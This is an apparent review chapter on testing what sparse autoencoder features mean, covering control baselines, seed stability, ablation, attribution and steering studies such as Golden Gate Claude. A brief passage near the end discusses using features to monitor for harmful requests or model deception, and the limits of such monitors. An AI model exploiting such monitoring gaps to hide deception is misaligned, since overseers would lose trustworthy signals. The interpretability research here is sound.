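A second version of the task checks whether a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. All five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge would have to guess and would be right about 20% of the time. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found a text from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest 51% of the time, so the weak text often looked different. It found a strong text among four weak ones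 only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A plausible explanation is that the strong text was the clearest example of what the five had in common, so the model chose one of the vaguer texts instead.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be simple on-off detectors of one concept. The results were too lopsided to give clear evidence of a smooth scale of intensity either.

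Crowdsourced studies often check only a neuron's top examples, partly because a fair sample of everything else requires so many ratings. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test weaker activations with fewer ratings. The method uses a model to choose the most informative images, corrects for that choice afterwards, and combines several people's ratings in a way that allows for mistakes. The raters judge whether a written description fits an image, so this is a test of labels, but the same sampling approach could reduce the number of ratings needed for prediction tests on ordinary activations.

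### Adding examples that don't activate the feature

Feature pages usually show only cases where the feature fires. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much other evidence helps. They trained sparse autoencoders on two image models, using four datasets: two of bird photographs, one of car photographs, and ImageNet. For each of the eight combinations, they tested 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The two photographs in a pair were similar overall, but one activated the feature at least six times as strongly as the other. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to choose which photograph activated the feature more strongly.

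The judge saw different evidence in each condition. "Top" and "bottom" examples are images with the highest and lowest activations. For a reconstruction, the researchers raised or lowered the feature's activation on a top example and used a decoder to turn the altered internal state back into an image. The averages here are over the eight combinations:

| Evidence | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
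| A written description based on top examples | 63.6% | 59.0–74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.8% | 61.0–74.7% |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 67.5% | 63.8–72.3% |
| Top and bottom examples | 71.7% | 67.9–76.9% |
| Top examples, bottom examples and reconstructions | 72.7% | 69.2–76.2% |

Bottom examples helped most, raising accuracy in all eight combinations by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points over top examples alone. The gain was smallest on ImageNet, which has many kinds of object. This makes sense if close contrasts are the most useful. In a collection of birds, a bottom example is another bird, so the judge can rule out "bird" as the feature's meaning and look for something narrower. A bottom example from ImageNet could be a teapot, which leaves "bird" and most other meanings possible.

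Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom examples raised scores by a further 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered them by 0.7 points in the other. A gain of about a point in any one combination could be chance, but the changes were mostly in the same direction. Reconstructions can help when several properties occur together. The top examples for one bird feature suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a certain tail pose or a bird in flight. Raising the activation made the tail whiter, which supported pale feathers as the meaning.

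The method isn't always that clear. When the researchers fed the altered images back into the model, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time. Some reconstructions must therefore have been misleading or uninformative, which may be why they added so little. (What such interventions reveal about a feature's role in the model is the subject of a later section.)

No people took part, so these gains may be larger or smaller for human readers. The test also left out features that fired often on backgrounds and those without enough well-separated pairs. Still, an average of 67% with top examples is low for a choice between two, given how much the activations differed. The choice was probably hard mostly because the photographs were so similar that knowing a feature's rough theme wasn't enough to tell them apart.

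Another comparison used 200 features from one of the bird collections. The judge was right 72.9% of the time when given top examples, bottom examples and reconstructions, and 67.1% of the time when given only a one-sentence description based on the same images. When the images were top examples alone, the gap between images and description was 0.5 points. A short description apparently keeps most of what top examples convey, but it loses much more when the page also includes bottom examples and reconstructions.

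## Whether a meaningless feature would look as meaningful

All of these tests used units from trained networks, so they can't show how much of the pattern on a page comes from something the network learned. Premise 5 is that a unit that encodes nothing would not produce an equally convincing page. Researchers test this by making pages for controls and checking how convincing they are.

A convincing page is evidence of a learned concept only to the extent that a unit without one would rarely produce such a page. The likelihood ratio turns this into a number:

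ratio = P(convincing page | learned concept) / P(convincing page | no learned concept)

Multiplying the odds before seeing the page by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Here are two invented cases, for a reader who starts with even odds that a feature carries a learned concept:

| | Convincing pages, learned concept | Convincing pages, no learned concept | Ratio | Probability of a learned concept after a convincing page |
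|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls rarely convince | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Controls usually convince | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |

Someone who looked only at features with learned concepts would see the same thing in both cases. The cases differ in the middle column, which only controls can provide.

Nobody has a set of features already known to carry learned concepts, so experiments compare controls with ordinary trained units. Some of these units may carry no concept, which would make the measured ratio smaller than the true one. If half of the trained units in the first row carried no concept, 50% of all the trained units would have convincing pages, and the measured ratio would be 5 instead of 9.

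### Random directions in image networks

The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the test images that most strongly activated single units in a network trained on handwritten digits. One unit's images shared a round lower stroke, and another's shared a straight diagonal one. They did the same for random directions, and those images had about as much in common. For example, one direction seemed to track a loop at the lower left. They found similar results in AlexNet with photographs.

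Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer contains. They judged rows of images by eye, without ratings or a count of failures. But the BERT study described earlier found the same thing in text, using annotators who didn't know which sets came from neurons.

Random directions are a fairly weak control, though, because a random direction in a trained network still combines the values of trained units. It can respond to a real concept that the network learned, and its top images may show that concept correctly. The result is therefore evidence against each unit having its own dedicated meaning, but not against the patterns coming from training.

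Giving the whole network random weights tests the second idea. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) reports such a test on an image network and a sound network. A unit counted as selective if at least four of its five strongest examples came from the same action class, out of 34 classes. The trained networks had selective units for 10 and 11 classes, and the random networks had them for one class each. With the threshold lowered to three of five, the trained networks covered 23 and 20 classes and the random ones 4 and 3. Chance alone would give about four classes at this lower threshold, assuming 512 units and equally common classes. So in this test, the strongest examples did distinguish learned units from unlearned ones.

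### Language models with random weights

This control is much harder to beat in a language model, at least when researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models.) They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

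- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model starts with for each token
- a noise control, which was the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

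Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then did the fuzzing task. The score was the probability that it would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5. The random models scored far closer to the trained models than to the noise control, which the researchers expected to score at chance. In the largest model, the trained version's scores even fell in the later layers. For example, two randomly chosen features from every fourth layer of the trained version average 0.92 over the first four of these layers and 0.79 over the last four.

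The trained and random models differed more in their features than in their scores. One feature from an untrained model fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about people who give lessons, simulation equipment or Asics shoes. A feature from a model with new random weights fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the samples Heap and colleagues show, nearly every feature from a random model responds to a single token like this. The trained model has such features too, but one in its layer 20 fires on parts of names in passages about Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. These names have no token in common, so a network has to learn something about the people, or at least about the texts that mention them, to group them.

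Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation in its top examples that falls on vocabulary token v. The entropy H is zero if all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models.

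### Autoencoders with frozen parts

The closest comparison keeps the trained model and the training text, and randomizes only part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three such baselines. The frozen decoder fixes each feature's direction dᵢ at a random value. The soft-frozen decoder lets training move each direction, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder fixes the weights wᵢ, which determine what activates a feature, at random values, so training can adjust only the decoder and how strongly an input must match those weights to activate the feature.

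These results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active on each token:

| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

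Explained variance is 1 for a perfect copy of the internal state and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average state. In the detection column, guessing would give 0.5. The last column measures how well someone can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. Automatic labels were scored by the share of 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, that GPT-4o mini classified correctly from the label. The average score was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder.

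Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is true only if the baseline can differ from test to test. The frozen decoder comes closest on detection, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on labels and editing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps are often small, though, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good score as proof that an autoencoder found the model's real features.

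For a feature page, the three baselines aren't equally relevant. What appears on the page depends on the encoder, and in both decoder baselines the encoder was free to learn. A feature could therefore learn to fire on kind words or measurements while adding a random direction to the copy. Its page would be accurate about what activates it. The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction that training prefers, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. (Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves room for only 0.31, and the detection score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, so this freedom can't explain everything.)

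The frozen encoder is the real test of premise 5, and its features had much lower label scores. About 30% of them scored above 0.7. Trained features averaged 0.90, so at least two-thirds of them must have scored 0.7 or more. If a score above 0.7 counts as convincing, the likelihood ratio is between 2.2 and 3.3, which would raise a 50% probability to between 69% and 77%. A good label score is therefore some evidence that training shaped what activates the feature, but probably weaker evidence than most readers would assume.

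Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and made artificial internal states by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Some features were much more common than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the same number of features as the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and almost all of those were the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

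An SAE can evidently reconstruct its input well from the wrong features. How often this happens in real models is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder, since their invented features were independent of each other. But it may be easier in one respect, because active features may interfere with each other less. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features interfere with any other by about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45 of a feature's strength. The same calculation for Gemma, with 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, gives 0.26.

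### Why controls can look meaningful

Much of the pattern is already in the text. As in the invented example of songs and village populations, an arbitrary direction often has related passages clustered at its far end. Repeats of a single token form an even simpler cluster, because every "Stark" enters the model as the same list of numbers, and random layers don't erase this. The noise control supports the explanation. It differs from the trained model only in that a token has no consistent starting list of numbers, and its features got poor labels.

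Heap and colleagues show with a little algebra how structure can survive random weights. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions out of many:

x = Dz

The columns of D are the directions, and z says how much of each is present, with most entries near zero. A layer that multiplies by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but z hasn't, so an SAE trained on the output could find the same ingredients as before. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small experiments with word vectors, passing the data through a random two-layer network made it easier to rebuild from a few directions. These experiments don't settle whether random transformers mostly preserve this structure or add to it.

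Showing only the top examples can make a direction seem much more specific to a concept than it is. For example, a concept might occur in 1% of tokens and happen to raise the value along some direction by two standard deviations, with values otherwise normally distributed. Only 18% of the tokens more than two standard deviations above average would involve the concept. But in a search of three million tokens, about 20 would lie more than 5.2 standard deviations above average, and nearly 99% of those would involve it. The top 20 would therefore look like the examples for a feature that detects only that concept. This can happen with any direction that varies with the input, whether or not it was learned.

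### Features that change with the random seed

Another check is to train an autoencoder twice, with different random starting values. If its features were the ones the model uses, both runs should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose found that they often don't. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize the total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

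By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two dictionaries of about 32,000 for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than SAEs that keep only the k largest activations.

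This is strong evidence that one dictionary is not a complete list of a model's features. If a dictionary has no feature for a concept, the model may still represent that concept, and another run might have found a feature for it.

It is much weaker evidence of whether a particular feature has a meaning. Features that appeared in more runs had higher label scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run had good labels. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its nearest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Perhaps the other run's dictionary divided legal citations differently, in which case both dictionaries could describe the same model accurately.

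Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. In a space as large as Llama's, the best match among 131,000 random directions would have a cosine below 0.1, so chance can't explain the shared features. But both runs used the same text, so both could pick up "Stark" from it. I expect single-token features would reappear in many runs even on an untrained model.

### Tests that separate trained features from controls

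One reply to these results is that an average score doesn't show how abstract the features are. A label like "fires on the word 'small'" is about the easiest kind to write and test, so a random model with many such features can score as well as a trained model whose features are more interesting but harder to describe. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say their result is about the scores, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

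They plotted each feature's label score against its entropy. In the random models, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens and had accurate labels. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a random version of their small model. Many of its features fired on single tokens. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them sensibly.

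The scoring method may also be at fault. One trained feature in the last layer that Heap and colleagues sampled has five examples, all about the company Procter & Gamble. Its automatic label is about short sequences of characters that look like fragments of words, and it scored 0.713. A person reading the page would have written a better label. If trained models have more features like this one, poor labels lower their average score and hide a real difference from random models. Label scores were also similar for a very small SAE for Pythia-1B and the standard one, even though the small one copied the model's internal states much less accurately.

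Automatic scores sometimes separate features from controls. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that learned dictionary features scored higher than both neurons and random directions. One of these features lost points because its label mentioned only the dollar sign, but the feature also fired on "£" and "€". However, random directions are easier to beat than an SAE trained on a random model.

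The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the kind of page. If every example highlights the same token, the ratio is close to 1, because SAEs on untrained models produce many such pages. If the highlighted tokens differ but share a theme, the page is much better evidence of learning, although the top examples of an arbitrary direction can also share a theme. Checking weaker activations and new text helps rule that out.

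A single-token page can still accurately show what activates the feature. The "Stark" feature may well fire on "Stark" and nothing else, which would make it a usable detector for that token. But that wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about Tony Stark. If a word is ambiguous, a reader can test whether the feature tracks its meaning by typing in two sentences that use it in different senses. A feature that responds equally to "trainers" meaning coaches and "trainers" meaning shoes is probably tracking the token, and an untrained network could have produced the same page.

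## What activates a feature and what the feature does

A feature can pass every test so far and still have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose a feature fires on every text about Lisbon and on nothing else, and an untrained network has no similar feature. But no later layer uses the direction it tracks. If someone set its activation to zero on every token, the model would write the same words, even about Lisbon. The feature's page accurately shows what activates it, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model uses it to write about Lisbon.

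Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a simple example of how this can happen in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* An internal state consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A feature that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing only that number doesn't affect the output. Similarly, a model could carry information about Lisbon along two directions and use only one.

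A feature can also have a simple function even when its inputs are hard to summarise. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire at the end of "salt and", "green bell", "Sgt." and "Dr", and each time raise the probability that the next word is "pepper". Its page would show recipes, a Beatles album and a soft drink, so a reader might call it polysemantic.

### Three ways to measure function

The easiest measure to use is the list of promoted tokens on the feature page. It would probably show what the pepper feature does if that feature were near the end of the network, but it ignores the effects of later layers. The list also contains only vocabulary tokens, so it is a poor guide to a feature that does something other than promote words, such as keeping track of position in a text.

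The second is ablation, which means removing the feature and comparing the outputs:

effect of removal = output with fᵢ set to 0 − output with fᵢ unchanged

Removing a feature tests it at its natural strength, but only on text where it fires. The test can also miss a role that two features share. If either of two features is enough to make the model write "Lisbon", the model will still write it when only one is removed.

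Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every feature, so researchers often estimate its effect first:

attribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, a list of how much the output would change for a tiny change in each number of the internal state. One backward pass through the model computes g, and the same g can be used for every feature. The result estimates how much the feature adds to the output. This estimate is accurate if the output changes roughly linearly as the feature's activation falls to zero.

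Templeton and colleagues compared these measures on a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured how strongly Claude 3 Sonnet preferred "Sacramento" to "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. The California feature had one of the five largest ablation effects but was the 97th most active. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", but it shows that a feature can be very active on a prompt and have little effect on the answer.

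The third measure is steering, which works on any prompt, including one where the feature would normally be inactive. But it can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. If raising a feature to ten times its usual maximum changes the output, the model can respond to that direction, but it may not rely on the feature at normal strength.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best-known example of a feature whose effect matches what activates it. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration let anyone talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it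 wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

This is good evidence about that one feature. The researchers named it from texts that activate it, then tested it in conversations where it would normally be inactive, so a prediction based on the name could have failed. A feature like the Lisbon one would have failed the test, because it would have had no effect on the model at any strength.

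Anthropic's demonstration with the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weak evidence about features in general. The researchers chose the feature because it was easy to interpret. Even if they had picked it at random, one success in one trial would be compatible with as few as about 5% of features behaving this way. The demonstration also doesn't show what the feature does at its ordinary strength, or whether the model needs it to talk about the bridge.

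Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a broader test of 29 features related to social bias and politics, again in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some behaved as their labels suggested. For instance, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. But the same feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%.

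Anthropic concluded that there is a disconnect between the contexts that activate a feature and the behaviour it produces. The measurements were noisy, with ten sampled answers per question. The steering also affected how the model read the question, which may explain some of the side effects. Still, measuring 29 features on fixed benchmarks shows much more about the typical feature than one memorable conversation does.

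Other researchers have had similar results with open models. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that it was very sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that features need different amounts of steering for the same effect. They could partly predict the amount from how closely neighbouring features crowd the feature's direction, with a rank correlation of at most 0.546 in absolute value.

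### Labels based on outputs

If a page of examples shows only what activates a feature, a label could also draw on how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels based on three kinds of evidence: the top examples, the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, and the tokens whose scores changed most when they turned the feature up. Combining evidence about activation and output might help with a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

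The researchers gave each label two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge picked which of the three sets of text matched the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

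For one group of Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, labels from top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from promoted tokens. Top examples generally did better on the input test, which their labels passed about 57% of the time here. Showing the labelling model both kinds of evidence raised the input result to 67%. Across the models they tested, combinations of all three kinds of evidence consistently beat labels from any single kind. (The one exception was a more elaborate method that wrote several labels from examples and kept the best, which won on the input test.)

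Both tests are fairly lenient. A label passes the first if there is any difference in average activation, and it passes the second if it fits better than just two random alternatives. A label based on top examples is a poor guide to the feature's effect if it fails tests this lenient half of the time.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the labels for 100 features that had passed both tests. The label from examples (the input label) and the label from promoted tokens (the output label) were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Labels that failed a test would probably match less often.

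The usual scores don't correct for this. Paulo and colleagues also scored labels by how well they explained the effect of an intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that this score correlated negatively with several of the scores based on activating text. That fits what Huang and colleagues found for neuron labels.

### Choosing features to steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the words "In my experience," and turned the feature up sharply. They then calculated the change in

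(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest as the next word, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

A feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it moderately had no clear effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer, which promoted "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

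Few of the 6,800 randomly chosen features in two Gemma models scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. A feature can have a low input score even when its inputs follow a pattern. The pepper feature, for example, would score zero because it fires before "pepper" and not on it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also came from a middle layer, so a feature that scores low on both measures may still have a strong and recognisable effect.

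Arad and colleagues then used the output score to decide which features to steer with. They tested the result on AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
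| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper says the filter improved scores two to three times, which is about right compared with the published AxBench scores. The researchers' own rerun is a fairer baseline, and compared with that, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the reported improvement came from differences between the two runs, perhaps because they used different instructions. The output score is clearly useful, but asking the model directly worked about twice as well.

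Researchers often choose features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing those with the highest correlations was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

### From activations to interventions

Guo and colleagues explain why no amount of data on activations and outputs from observed text is guaranteed to be enough to predict the effect of steering. Natural text moves a model's internal state only in some directions, and steering can push it in a direction that no observed text has. Two networks could have the same activations and outputs on all the observed text but respond differently to steering. Any statistic based only on those activations and outputs would be the same for both networks, so it couldn't show which response to expect.

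The examples, histogram and density on a feature page are all evidence of this kind. More text helps if it moves the state in new directions, but sometimes no text can. In the example with two equal numbers, the numbers are equal on every text, so even a billion texts wouldn't answer the question. Someone with access to the weights can answer it by changing one number or computing the gradient.

The researchers measured how much this matters in four language models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each feature, they fitted a straight line relating its activation to the model's confidence in the answer, and used the slope to predict the effect of steering. The typical effect estimated from the gradient was only 2.8 to 4.6% of that prediction, so the slope overstated it by a factor of more than 20. For small pushes, the gradient matched the real effect almost exactly.

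They also removed features one at a time. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct direction in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the fitted line did so in 17 to 35%. The line did worse than a coin toss partly because the study counts a prediction of no change as wrong. The line used activations only at the last token, so it predicted no change for features that fired only on earlier tokens. Lines fitted to activations averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

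For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that ranked first by a statistical measure of importance barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it is an illustration, not a typical case.

The gradient has limits too, because it predicts the effects of strong steering poorly. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, most effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted size. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, so a test like that and a gradient can't replace each other. The gradient describes only small changes around normal behaviour.

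### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a real intervention can mislead if researchers report only the average. Suppose steering raises the probability of the intended answer by ten percentage points on 70 prompts and lowers it by ten on another 30. The average gain of four points looks like a small but consistent success, even though steering lowered the probability on 30% of the prompts.

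*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes a real case. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly as the steering got stronger, but a significant fraction of the questions moved the opposite way. (The note doesn't put a number on the fraction, and the steering used directions found by a different method from sparse autoencoders.)

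The note's second case concerns an autoencoder feature. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The feature seemed important on average, but it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. A histogram of effects on individual prompts would be better still, since a few large failures can produce the same variance as many small ones.

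### Features of the data and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers object more broadly that studying one layer's activations in isolation tends to find features of the data instead of features of the model. Text reflects more regularities in the world than a finite model can use. The unused ones can still leave traces in the model's activations, because the activations are computed from the text. Training an autoencoder to reproduce those activations doesn't separate the regularities the model uses from the ones it doesn't.

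The researchers illustrate this with a model that processes images of red and blue squares and circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model has four features: red, blue, square and circle. Two of these are active on any image. An autoencoder with four features would do better by learning "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", because only one of those is active at a time. The page for "red square" would have no false alarms or misses, but the model doesn't use that combination as a unit.

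Steering might not reveal the mistake. Turning up the "red square" feature adds both redness and squareness, so the model would probably start to describe red squares, which would fit the label. To find the error, someone would have to show that later layers respond to the two parts independently.

Critics of the argument replied that "red square" and "red circle" together contain the same information as "red", so an explanation that uses the combinations is less tidy but not false. They also argued that a layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain everything the model needs from that point on. Critics also pointed out that interventions can already test whether a model uses a feature.

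The researchers answered that the first reply would also justify using raw neurons, since neurons represent the internal state completely and the model's features are combinations of them. By that standard, an autoencoder would be unnecessary. They also argued that if finding the right features requires studying the later layers, activations alone weren't enough. On interventions, they replied that a direction merely close to the right one could also produce the expected change. They agreed that they had not shown the approach to be hopeless, and suggested training on several layers at once or breaking down the model's weights directly.

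The critics are right that a combined feature can be useful to a person even if the model divides things differently. For example, "red square" is a good label for searching a collection of images. But the objection to premise 6 holds, because that premise is about what the model uses the feature for, and activations can't show that. The toy examples can't show how often real features go wrong in this way.

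### Which uses need which kind of meaning

Someone who wants to find texts about Lisbon in a large dataset can use the Lisbon feature even though the model doesn't use it. A feature can also flag harmful requests without affecting the model's output, as long as it is specific and sensitive enough on the kind of text being screened. The earlier tests are enough to judge a feature for these uses, so steering is unnecessary.

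A feature can fire because of what a text is about, without indicating what the model is about to do. For example, a feature that fires on deception might fire because a user asked for a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A developer would need evidence connecting the feature to the model's own behaviour before treating it as a warning that the model is deceiving someone.

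To explain a particular answer, researchers need to use ablation or attribution on that prompt, because a feature can be active without contributing to the answer. To change a model's behaviour, they need to test steering at the strength and on the kinds of prompt that people will use, and check for side effects on other subjects. They don't necessarily need a good explanation of which inputs activate the feature. Someone who wants a model to write "pepper" less often could turn down the pepper feature without working out why recipes, a Beatles album and a soft drink all activate it.
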